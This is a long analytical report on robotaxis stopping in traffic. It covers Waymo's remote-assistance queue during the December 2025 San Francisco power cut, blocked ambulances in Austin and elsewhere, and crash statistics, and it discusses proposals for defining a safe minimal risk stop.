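Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because a Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US crash investigator, examined that case. A Waymo van also acted on incorrect guidance in Chandler in 2021, when it became stuck among traffic cones.

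The check works best when the sensors clearly contradict the advice, as they did with the cyclist. But a car usually requests help because its software can't resolve something, and it may then have little independent evidence with which to test the answer. If the software can't determine whether a bus's stop sign is out, for example, the car has no good way to detect that the agent is wrong.

The check can also make the car reject advice that would have worked. This may have happened to Lou Pizzichillo, an Atlanta pastor, on his first Waymo ride. On 1 November 2026, Attack of the Fanboy reported on his video of the ride. The car was trying to leave a car park whose exit had a height bar with a row of hanging chains. It began a three-point turn and stopped halfway, sideways across a two-lane road between parking structures. The car's screen showed a message that a team was working to get it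 moving, while other drivers steered round it.

A Waymo representative then spoke to him through the car's audio system and tried to get the software to "detect that there is a way out of here". When that failed, the representative said he would bring in another specialist because the car was "not taking my suggestion".

The story comes only from Pizzichillo's posts, and the report doesn't include the date of the ride or how it ended. Pizzichillo joked that the chains had scared the car. Waymo had earlier recalled vehicles over collisions with gates, chains and poles, so its software may now be more cautious around them, though nobody has shown that this caused the stop. It's also unclear whether the suggested path was a good one. If the car had detected something solid there, it was right not to take that path, but it still needed another way out of the road.

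Passengers' accounts can also be unclear about what the helper did. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a ride that Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, took during a storm in May. Her car got stuck three times, and a journey that should have taken about 20 minutes took two and a half hours. She said that a customer service agent had to reverse the car manually, once out of a flooded church car park and once out of water under a bridge. Waymo maintains that its agents never drive the cars. Both accounts could be true if the agent suggested a path backwards and the software drove it, which would look much like remote driving to a passenger.

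Knudsen's case also shows that the wait grows quickly once advice is not enough. A notification gave an estimated wait of 54 minutes for roadside help. After she spoke to a representative, an Uber with a human driver picked her up in about 20 minutes. Help can be slow even when remote staff are available and engaged. A Zoox safety director said in Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* that some Zoox cars took about 10 minutes to get out of an area of Las Vegas blocked by police activity, with the help of remote assistants.

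### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city. Many traffic lights went out. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where cars take turns, as Californian drivers are also supposed to do. The car could usually do this alone, but it sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's account from a few days later, explains that it had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. They had worked well in smaller power cuts.

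Waymo's later filing and the report in Fortune give the following sequence:

- **From noon**, the cars encountered dark signals but had no notable trouble with them.
- **At about 3 pm**, Waymo began to recall some cars because its own facilities had lost power.
- **At about 5 pm**, the number of confirmation requests rose well above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions until one came.
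- **At about 5.55 pm**, Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or bring them back.
- **On Sunday afternoon**, it resumed service, except in areas that still had no electricity.

A Mission District resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his home and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them. Elsewhere, cars stopped in the middle of junctions, some with hazard lights flashing.

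Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The filing also reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The state's definition covers stops in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo argues that it can't always tell from its logs whether a car needed help. It adds that the total includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion or behind other stationary vehicles. Even if all these stops had been at dark signals, there would have been about one for every 4.4 successful crossings, so the true rate at the signals was probably lower.

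SFCTA, the county transport authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That figure is almost certainly the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area and one car could stop several times. According to Waymo, the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops. SFCTA counts at least 63 stops in which somebody had to retrieve the car, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. Waymo notes that some of the retrieved cars were already parked out of the way.

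The stops lasted at least two minutes each, so together they lasted at least 53 hours, and the real total could be much larger. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic. It also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although two weeks earlier it had published the worldwide numbers needed to estimate one. The number of agents available to San Francisco that evening remains unknown.

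Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, according to Waymo's timeline.

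### How a queue of requests grows

That hour could matter because requests pile up when they arrive faster than agents can answer them. Suppose 70 agents each answer one request a minute, and 100 new requests arrive every minute. The queue grows by 30 a minute, so after half an hour 900 requests are waiting. The next request then waits about 13 minutes (900 ÷ 70), even though each answer still takes only a minute.

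The queue also remains after the surge ends. If new requests fall to 50 a minute, the agents shorten the queue by only 20 a minute and need another 45 minutes to clear it.

Late answers can make the queue grow faster. By the time an agent replies, the traffic around the car may have changed too much for the car to use the advice, so it sends another request. If this happens with a fifth of the answers, 14 of the 70 requests that agents handle each minute return to the queue, which then grows by 44 a minute instead of 30.

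Ordinary variation would almost never produce a surge like this. If cars send requests for help independently, at an average of 40 a minute, the standard deviation is about √40, or 6.3, so a minute with 70 requests would be nearly five standard deviations above the average. During a power cut, the requests are not independent, because hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at the same time. A staffing level that looks generous on a normal day may therefore be far too low during a power cut.

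This example exaggerates in one respect. A car waiting for an answer doesn't usually send new requests, and only 829 cars were in the affected area, so a queue of 900 there was impossible. A better model has a fixed number of cars that alternate between driving and waiting. Let N be the number of cars, c the number of answers the agents can give per minute, and T the average number of minutes a car drives between requests. When the agents are fully occupied, each car gets one answer every N ÷ c minutes, so the average wait, including the answer itself, is

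W = N ÷ c − T

With 800 cars and 70 answers a minute, N ÷ c is 11.4 minutes. The table shows how the wait changes as the cars ask less often. In its last row the agents can keep up, so the formula no longer applies and the wait is just the minute it takes to answer.

| Driving time between requests | Average wait | Cars standing at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 7.4 minutes | 520 |
| 8 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 240 |
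| 16 minutes | 1 minute | 47 |

Halving the number of help requests cuts the number of standing cars from 520 to 240. Doubling the staff to 140, with the cars still requesting help every four minutes, would have the same effect. Halving the requests again almost eliminates the queue. A software change that removes unnecessary requests can therefore help as much as hiring many more staff, and it can reach the whole fleet much sooner.

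All of these numbers except the approximate number of agents are invented. They are also based on every agent being available to one city and able to answer every kind of question, but Waymo's 70 agents serve all of its cities and need separate certification for each type of request.

### Other possible explanations

Soon after the power cut, Bryant Walker Smith, the autonomous vehicle researcher who commented on the Chandler case, suggested several other causes in his post *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He labeled them as speculation and later added Waymo's own explanation.

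The power cut may also have disabled wireless communications, leaving the cars unable to receive advice. Axios later reported that the outage knocked out mobile networks. Smith said he had not asked Waymo whether its cars could switch between several networks or use something other than a mobile connection. Waymo described delayed answers, not lost connections, so at least some of the requests were getting through. A partial network failure could still have lengthened the delays.

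The cars might also have rejected all the agents' suggestions, as the car in the Atlanta car park later seemed to do. More than 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on, which suggests that any such rejections were usually temporary, but they could still have caused the delays.

Smith's third suggestion was that Waymo had managed its queue badly. Elsewhere in the industry, he had seen companies without good systems for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests when there were too many. Poor sorting can make delays keep growing, beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at the March hearing that it had since created a triage system for operational problems. This is consistent with Smith's idea but doesn't show that poor sorting caused the jams.

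He also noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. Suppose five Waymos are in a line at a dark signal and all have asked for help. If an agent answers the fourth car first, that car still can't move because the ones ahead are blocking it. Answering the front car first lets it go and the others move up, but a queue that treats every car separately doesn't give the front one priority.

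Smith also argues that if a car waits for help in a live lane where a human driver would not stop, its system may need to be classified as level 3 rather than level 4. He has proposed a minimum standard for an acceptable fallback stop.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to let the cars request human help less often. Within days of the power cut, it announced an update that would give them information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". By the end of January, Waymo could mark a whole area as without power. It had also set up an internal alert for spikes in requests about dead traffic lights, which should let staff act sooner than they did in December.

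At the March hearing, Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said that the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights during a region-wide outage (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Allison Drutchas, a lawyer for Waymo, told a federal safety forum that the extra check with remote assistance is normally a safeguard but was counterproductive in the power cut. In such conditions, she said, the car should rely on its own decision and proceed even if nobody has answered.

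Waymo has concluded that waiting (S in the earlier formula) does much more harm than usual in a power cut, because each stopped car adds to the jam and to the queue for help. The confirmation checks presumably caught some mistakes, though Waymo hasn't said how many. Without the checks, the car has to recognise for itself when a dark junction is not a four-way stop. In the San Francisco outage, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, so a car that took its turn there could have gone against an officer's signal. Waymo's November 2026 recall, which partly concerned such junctions, suggests that the software still did not handle them reliably.

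The update may also help less when a single signal fails, because there is no regional outage to report. The Miami Herald described a video from Atlanta in which three Waymos stopped at a broken light that was flashing red and blocked every lane in one direction. The video's date is uncertain, so it isn't clear whether the cars already had the new software.

Others want changes outside the software. The mayor of San Francisco, Daniel Lurie, said Waymo had responded well once the city told it about the problems, but he wanted the company to be more proactive, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help. A rule could,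 for example, require a company to demonstrate what its fleet does when requests for help reach several times their normal level. A fixed ratio of agents to cars would be easier to inspect but less informative, because a ratio that is ample when cars rarely need help can be far too low when they all need it at once.

### When many cars stop at once

Besides sharing helpers, the cars in a robotaxi fleet usually run the same software and depend on the same company systems, and often on the same mobile networks. A fault in any of these can stop cars that are miles apart.

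In August 2023, as many as ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked traffic. Cruise said that a large music festival in Golden Gate Park, on the other side of the city, had overloaded the wireless network and delayed its connection to the cars. If Cruise's explanation is right, its cars could get stuck because of heavy phone use elsewhere in the city.

A much larger stop occurred in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, froze at the same time. Some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads and trapped their passengers for up to two hours. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, reports that the authorities suspended new autonomous driving permits nationwide a few weeks later, which prevented companies from adding cars,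 starting new tests or expanding to more cities. Gioino calls the event a glitch but gives no official cause, so it is unclear from her account whether the fault was in the cars, Baidu's central systems or the connection between them.

Street layout did not cause these mass stops. In Wuhan, it is very unlikely that more than 100 cars met a confusing street at the same moment, and an elevated road is usually simpler to drive than the streets below it. Cruise blamed the wireless network for the North Beach stop. In San Francisco in December 2025, the junctions had the same layout as the day before, and Waymo's cars crossed junctions with dark traffic lights for about five hours before their requests for help built up into a backlog. More training on roundabouts or narrow lanes would not have prevented these stops. The cars needed a way to finish the trip, or at least get out of traffic, without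 waiting for an outside system to respond.

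## What a stopped car does to other people on the road

When a robotaxi waits in a traffic lane, its passengers wonder whether to get out, an ambulance crew looks for another route, a bus queues behind it, and drivers approaching from behind have to notice it in time. Delays are fairly easy to document, but injuries from delay are harder to trace. A crash usually produces a police report, while nobody routinely records how a few extra minutes affected a patient waiting for an ambulance.

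### The Austin ambulance, March 2026

At 1.58 am on 1 March 2026, emergency services received the first call about a mass shooting near a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. About eight minutes later, a Waymo on its way to collect a passenger stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance. Roger Patterson, a commander in the county ambulance service, gave this timing at a city hearing in April, according to The Austin Chronicle. Fox News' *Waymo autonomous car blocks ambulance crew responding to deadly Austin mass shooting* describes a bystander's video in which the car is sideways across the road, repeatedly moving and stopping.

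The ambulance took another route, and none of the officials' accounts gives the number of minutes it lost. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a police officer cleared the street within two minutes of arriving by driving the car into a parking garage. The ambulance service said in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) that the car briefly interfered with one ambulance but did not significantly affect patient care. In Fox 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, an official said more than 20 ambulances and other units responded, the first within 57 seconds. A large effect on patients therefore seems unlikely, although this is the service's own judgement and not a review of individual cases.

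A second blockage that night received much less attention. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances when four or five Waymos stopped at Sixth and Guadalupe, and ambulances began to back up behind them. Police and firefighters waved the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote assistance. The city found that the first blockage, on Nueces Street, did not harm patients, but the effect of the second remains unclear. Austin expects robotaxi companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet away from a major emergency, but Patterson said the zone that night was much smaller.

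Reports of the casualties differ mostly because the numbers changed. Fox 7 Austin first reported three dead, including the gunman, and 14 wounded. Fox News reported three people shot dead and 13 wounded, which fits if one of the 14 had since died. The Texas Tribune later reported that the gunman had killed three people and injured 15. The Austin Chronicle counted four dead, including the gunman, which agrees with the Tribune's count.

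### Longer delays with less publicity

The longest ambulance delay on record here happened during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the state regulator, describes an ambulance that set out at 5.14 pm and met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5.28 and called again at 5.55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. The filing does not report the patient's condition or explain why the crew could not go round the car.

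Stopped cars also took up emergency dispatchers' time. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, on a day when they received about 40% more emergency calls than usual.

In Dallas, a Waymo reportedly blocked emergency crews for more than three minutes at a fatal gas explosion. The source, OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), is a database entry with an AI-generated summary, so its details need checking. It attributes part of the delay to a remote worker who asked a police officer for identification before acting. This is a sensible security check, but it may have held up the crews in an emergency.

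### Buses, trams and the drivers behind

A tram cannot steer around a stopped robotaxi, as a car sometimes can. In San Francisco, staff at Muni, the city's bus and tram network, logged 12 incidents with driverless cars between September 2022 and 8 March 2023. Records obtained by WIRED show that these caused at least 83 minutes of direct delay, or about seven minutes per incident. On the day of the power cut, stopped Waymos blocked Muni vehicles in at least seven incidents and delayed one vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA, which runs Muni, believes its staff did not record every incident that day because they were busy keeping the service running.

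If a stopped car delays a tram carrying 80 passengers by seven minutes, the passengers lose more than nine hours in total. A robotaxi planner that counts only its own passenger's time would leave out almost all of this loss.

Other drivers may have nobody to ask for help. In a video posted in May 2026, a woman said she had spent 50 minutes behind two motionless Waymos at a traffic light. She also said the light had gone through about ten cycles, which would usually take only 10 to 20 minutes, so one of her figures is probably wrong. Wilson (2026), in *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move*, reports that she called the emergency number and learned that somebody else had already called. One Waymo then reversed, opening a gap, and another driver guided her through it.

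### Passengers in a car that will not move

Passengers in a stopped car have to decide whether it is safer to stay inside or get out onto the road. Waymo (2026) told the California regulator that it advises passengers to stay seated with their seat belts on, though they may leave if they judge it best. Its support staff contact passengers when the software detects an interrupted trip, and passengers can also call support from the car's screen or the app.

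This advice makes sense on a busy road, where a person on foot has less protection than a person in a car. It fails when the car has stopped somewhere dangerous. Wilson mentions a passenger in Phoenix who fled on foot in January 2026 after a Waymo drove onto light rail tracks and a train approached. Another passenger climbed out of a window after a car drove into floodwater, according to Puresource News. Both cars were wrong to drive on, but once they had stopped, the passengers were safer outside. General instructions cannot cover both kinds of stop, so a passenger may quickly need help from somebody who can see where the car is.

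### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

More than 100,000 people came to the north of San Francisco on 4 July 2026 to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. Afterwards, Waymos were stopped in heavy traffic in and around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Waymo declined to give a total, and estimates vary. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens and quoted a witness who saw about 20. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) put the number at around a dozen. A photo caption in KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) mentions more than 30 in one parking area. Witnesses in different places could all have counted correctly.

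Waymo told KQED that many of the cars drove away when the congestion cleared, but others had run out of charge while idling and needed a tow. An electric robotaxi's computers and sensors use power even when it is stopped, so a car that waits long enough can drain its battery and keep blocking the road after the original jam has cleared. Planning software that assigns no penalty to waiting would not account for this until the battery was nearly empty.

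One stopped car could also hold up the cars behind it. At Lake and Arguello streets, a line of robotaxis waited behind a disabled Waymo instead of driving round it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). A resident said a long queue of human drivers slowly realised that the Waymos were not moving and overtook them one by one. Sam Gebler, the president of the firefighters' union, had told a hearing in March that when the first car in a line can't handle a situation, the others stop too.

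Lost phone service may have made matters worse. Many people in the area had no signal, and Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications cannot get help. Nobody has confirmed that the Waymos lost their connection.

It is hard to say how much of the gridlock the robotaxis caused. The Waymos clearly lengthened the queue at Lake and Arguello, but nobody has published an estimate of the citywide delay with and without them. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the mayor blames immobilised autonomous vehicles for stopping traffic and trapping Muni shuttles. Waymo pointed to unplanned road closures, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*. But the crowd had already overwhelmed the transport system. Streetsblog SF's *Lack of Good Transit Is the Real Culprit* (2026) reports that Muni had 41,000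 more boardings than on the previous 4 July, and that 30-minute trips took two to three times as long. One bus passenger told KQED that her bus had moved less than a block in 45 minutes, and she blamed human drivers who ignored traffic laws.

### The incident analysis by Tandon and colleagues

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that a stop which lowers the risk of a crash can still obstruct traffic, delay emergency crews and leave other people to clear the road. They support this with a table of 11 publicly documented incidents or groups of incidents from 2022 to 2026, drawn from news reports, city documents and a legislative hearing. They do not describe how they searched for cases or chose which to include. They call the table a small sample, though they also say they aimed for a representative one.

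The researchers labelled each of the 11 rows with the part or parts of the driving system that they thought had fallen short: perception, planning or control. Seven rows have two labels. Control appears seven times, planning six and perception five.

The paper attributes the Austin incident to failures in perception and planning, because the car would have needed to recognise an emergency and then plan a way out of the ambulance's path. This is a reasonable guess, but Waymo explained the incident to the city only in a confidential briefing, and a bystander's video cannot show what the software detected. The car might have recognised the ambulance but found no path it was allowed to take.

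The Cruise jam in North Beach is labelled "control", but Cruise blamed the wireless network, a cause that does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. The labels are therefore more useful for finding research topics, such as teaching cars to understand hand signals, than for working out what went wrong.

The table also cannot show how often cars stop badly or which kind of failure is most common. Five of the 11 rows come from a single hearing in the California legislature in April 2024, so a different choice of speakers could have changed nearly half the table. One row covers repeated unplanned stops in San Francisco but counts the same as a row about one car. Another is about a food delivery robot. Some rows describe vehicles that moved when they should not have, including one that drove away from police and one that dragged a pedestrian.

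Like the press reports, the table has no denominator, such as miles driven or passes through emergency scenes. *When Stopping Fails* shows convincingly that stopping can cause harm, but it gives no reason to think that, say, seven in every 18 failures involve control.

### What the official counts include

City and company records are more systematic than press reports, but each counts something different:

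| Record | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Muni reports of delays or near misses with driverless cars | September 2022 to 8 March 2023 | 12 |
| San Francisco Fire Department incidents with driverless cars | About six months to August 2023 | 55 |
| Reports to San Francisco agencies during the power cut | 20 December 2025, 2 pm to midnight | 42 |
| Waymo stops of at least two minutes in the affected area | 20 December 2025, noon to 11 pm | 1,593 |
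| Austin's log of problems with autonomous vehicles | 2023 to spring 2026 | 248 |

The fire department's figure, from KUNC's *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* (2023), includes cars that drove through emergency tape as well as cars that blocked crews. Austin's log also mixes collisions, near misses, stalls and ignored police directions, and the city does not verify the reports.

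The two December figures work out to about one report for every 38 long stops, which gives a rough idea of how much city records miss. The periods differ by an hour or two, a quarter of the reports mentioned several cars, and many of the stops probably bothered nobody. Even so, reports alone would have shown the city only a small share of the stops that the cars logged. Reports rose sevenfold from six the previous Saturday, but without Waymo's figure for that day, we can't know whether stops rose as much.

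Organisations can disagree even about events that left a physical trace. Waymo told the regulator that it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand during the outage, while SFMTA reported at least four in its filing.

Better data exist, but outsiders cannot use most of them. In 2024 California's regulator, the CPUC, decided to require reports on long stops, or "stoppage events". Waymo claims confidentiality for the figures in its quarterly reports, though it made an exception for the December totals. San Francisco wants to know where the cars stopped, for how long, and how close they were to fire stations or tram lines, so it has asked the regulator to reject such claims. Duration matters especially because a count of stops does not distinguish a two-minute stop from one that blocks the road for 50 minutes.

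The trend is uncertain for the same reason. By early 2024, the fire department's incident numbers had fallen, but *Driverless car chaos in SF is on the decline* attributes most of the fall to Cruise taking its fleet off the road, so it is little evidence of how well the remaining cars drove. In April 2026, San Francisco's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told federal officials that she was seeing "backsliding" in behaviour that had previously improved, according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. That July, the national regulator, NHTSA, described a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency workers in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* and told companies to fix it. Neither statement included a rate, so fleet growth may account for some of what the crews noticed.

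### The risk of being hit while standing still

Other drivers may run into a stopped car or swerve into somebody else to avoid it. The chance of a crash during one stop is roughly

chance of a crash = v × t × m

where v is the number of vehicles that approach in that lane each minute, t is the length of the stop in minutes, and m is the chance that any one driver fails to avoid the obstacle. The table uses invented numbers for a five-minute stop:

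| Road | v | m | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential street | 1 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Busy city street | 10 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Freeway lane | 25 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 800 |

A stopped car is most dangerous on a freeway, where more drivers approach it, they have less time to react, and any collision is more severe. A car at 60 mph has nearly six times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 mph. The risk grows in proportion to how long the robotaxi is stopped, at least until a queue forms. After that, approaching drivers reach the back of the queue first, and a crash there may not involve the robotaxi at all.

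SFMTA's filing describes blocked vehicles during the December stops but no collision with a stopped Waymo. If none of the 1,593 stops led to a crash, a standard rule for zero events puts the risk below about 3 ÷ 1,593, or 1 in 530 per stop, with 95% confidence. That limit is far too high to be reassuring. The stops also happened together on slow, congested streets, so the result is almost no use for estimating the risk from a lone car stopped on a fast road.

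Figures for ordinary breakdowns in live lanes, which come largely from motorways, would help to estimate m, but they would not apply directly to robotaxis. A human-driven car that breaks down usually has a mechanical fault and cannot move, whereas nearly all of the long Waymo stops in December ended with the car driving on. A robotaxi also normally keeps its lights and hazard signals working, at least while the battery lasts. But an empty robotaxi cannot wave traffic past, put out a warning triangle, or ask bystanders to help push it aside, as a human driver can. Ordinary breakdowns also rarely happen to dozens of cars at once.

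### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, or about 55 fewer over the full distance.

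Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with NHTSA. The figures for human drivers come from police records, which miss many minor crashes, so Waymo raises them, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo makes no such adjustment to the figures for serious injuries.

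The improvement varies by type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All types, including others | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. This is partly because the other types have become rare for Waymo. A careful car can also avoid hitting the vehicle ahead more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind.

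The 48% fall may hide a lack of improvement in how often Waymo's cars are hit from behind. The human benchmark counts every vehicle in a crash, including both the striking and the struck car in a two-car front-to-rear crash. Human-driven cars would therefore be the struck vehicle in about half of the 169 benchmark cases, or roughly 85. If Waymo's cars almost never hit anyone from behind, they were the struck vehicle in nearly all of their 88 cases, and they are hit about as often as human-driven cars. This is only a possibility, because the summary figures don't show which vehicle was struck or whether it was stationary. The comparison still suggests that unexpected stops have not caused a large excess of rear-end injuries on city streets.

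The comparison also counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, so it leaves out those that an in-lane stop can cause indirectly. If a driver swerves round a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the crash does not count. Waymo has a fair reason for this rule, because police data on human drivers omit untouched vehicles too. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where stopping is most dangerous.

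### Why injuries can fall while obstruction rises

On one December day in San Francisco, Waymo's cars had more than eight times as many long stops as they had injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. The stops could leave the crash rate unchanged, because a car that blocks a tram for 41 minutes without touching anything has not crashed. Some of the same caution probably contributes to both the long stops and the low number of injury crashes.

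There is also no published figure for how often human drivers obstruct others per million miles in the areas where Waymo operates, whether by double-parking, stalling in junctions or failing to move for ambulances. Many emergency crews believe robotaxis obstruct them more often than human drivers do. They may be right, but the available counts cannot measure the difference.

On present evidence, Waymo's cars almost certainly prevent more injuries than their stops cause. The estimate of 55 fewer serious crashes is based on a large amount of driving, while none of the blocked ambulances described here had a documented effect on a patient. But the evidence on patients is thin, and the worst harm from obstruction could come on a single day. In its filing, SFMTA raises the case of a major earthquake, when gas leaks might start fires while damaged roads limit the routes for fire engines and evacuation.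 A large fleet stopped on the few remaining routes could do serious harm within hours, and years of good crash statistics would not have revealed that risk.

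## What standards and laws accept as a safe stop

SAE's examples of a minimal risk condition include a stop in the car's current path of travel, so a robotaxi that halts in front of a tram may still have done everything its designers promised. Critics say a car has failed if it stops in a live lane when it could have reached the kerb, even if the definition allows it. The dispute matters because the definition helps determine which systems count as level 4 and which bad stops a regulator learns about.

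### Attainable and expected stops

Bryant Walker Smith, who suggested several explanations for the San Francisco jams, thinks SAE's term covers two different ideas. In a proposal on the Stanford CIS website, he gives each its own name:

- The attainable minimal risk condition is the state that the car can reach given every constraint on it, including faults and limits in the automated driving system.
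- The expected minimal risk condition is the state that the car should reach given the constraints of the road and the rest of the vehicle. Faults and limits in the automated driving system do not count.

He illustrates the difference with three level 4 cars. Each stops in a live lane, switches on its hazard lights and calls for help.

| What happened | Attainable | Expected | Did the system fail? |
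|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft broke in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane | No |
| A blizzard or crash made a narrow road impassable | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane | No |
| A collision with a deer knocked out critical sensors | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder | Yes |

After the deer strike, the car can still roll and steer, and the shoulder may be empty. But the system cannot detect whether the path to the shoulder is clear, so stopping in the lane may be its best option. Smith thinks the car should stop there, but he counts the stop as a failure because the system's own inability to detect a clear path keeps the car from reaching the shoulder.

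He does not think every such failure proves bad design, although a lack of backup sensors might. Engineers expect parts to break sometimes and plan for it. A human driver blinded by a deer might also stop in the lane, but a manufacturer can redesign a car, unlike a human driver, to include a second set of sensors.

Smith uses this distinction to set a minimum standard, which he calls a floor. When a trip cannot or should not continue, the car should stop outside any active travel lane unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. Poor design does not excuse a car from this standard. If a power failure leaves a car stuck in a travel lane because the company left out an adequate backup power supply, the car has still failed to meet it.

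The floor is easy to apply to the van that blocked a road in Chandler in 2021. Its mechanical parts were working and the road was passable, so the stop would count as a failure under Smith's test. The floor is harder to apply in Franklin Hills, Los Angeles, where parked cars fill both sides of the street and leave no space outside the lane for any vehicle. A literal reading would therefore excuse a robotaxi that stalls there, but a local driver would have backed into a driveway and carried on without needing a fallback.

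The phrase "cannot or should not" leaves open whether the system's own ability or a competent driver's determines if the trip can continue. On the first reading, a car that cannot work out how to proceed may stop where it is if the street offers nowhere better. On the second, the car has already failed when it abandons a trip that a competent driver could have continued. Smith's later comments on the power cut suggest the second reading, since he compares the robotaxis with what a human driver would have done at the same junctions.

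### Level 4 without a floor

Smith's main argument for a floor concerns the line between levels 3 and 4. It runs as follows:

1. A level 4 system is one that reaches a minimal risk condition without help from a person.
2. Suppose that a minimal risk condition is whatever stopped state the system can reach in the circumstances.
3. Then every system that can reliably stop will always reach one.
4. So every such system is level 4, and nothing is left in level 3.

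This conflicts with how engineers use the levels. The classic level 3 system prompts a person to take over and, if nobody responds, stops the car but doesn't consistently move it to the shoulder. Under the second step, that stop would be a minimal risk condition, so the system would count as level 4 because it can't consistently reach the shoulder.

The present definition requires a stop to be stable and to reduce the risk of a crash. This is a low bar, because almost any controlled stop is safer than a moving car with nobody able to drive it. SAE's example of a level 3 system seems to imply a stricter standard. That system needs a person wherever there is no clear hard shoulder, which it would not if any stop were good enough. Smith makes much the same point when he writes that his expected condition fits the way SAE already separates the levels.

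He would also keep the attainable condition, to describe what a damaged system did. Under his scheme, the expected condition is the same at levels 3 and 4, but the person has to achieve it at level 3 and the system has to at level 4.

The proposal depends on separating the automated driving system from the rest of the vehicle, which Smith concedes is tricky in theory and in practice. He gives the example of a brake actuator, the device that applies the brakes on command. Whether it belongs to the automated driving system or to the car might depend on whether an ordinary car would have one too. A robotaxi designed from the start without a driver's seat may have no obvious dividing line. If its brake actuator fails and it stops in the lane, whether the automated driving system has failed depends on whether the actuator is classified as part of it.

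Smith replies that SAE already draws this line. SAE's taxonomy has a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for what the vehicle does when the automated driving system can no longer act. This shows that the line is usable, but two engineers might still draw it in different places. That problem doesn't arise for most of the halts in this report, because no part had broken.

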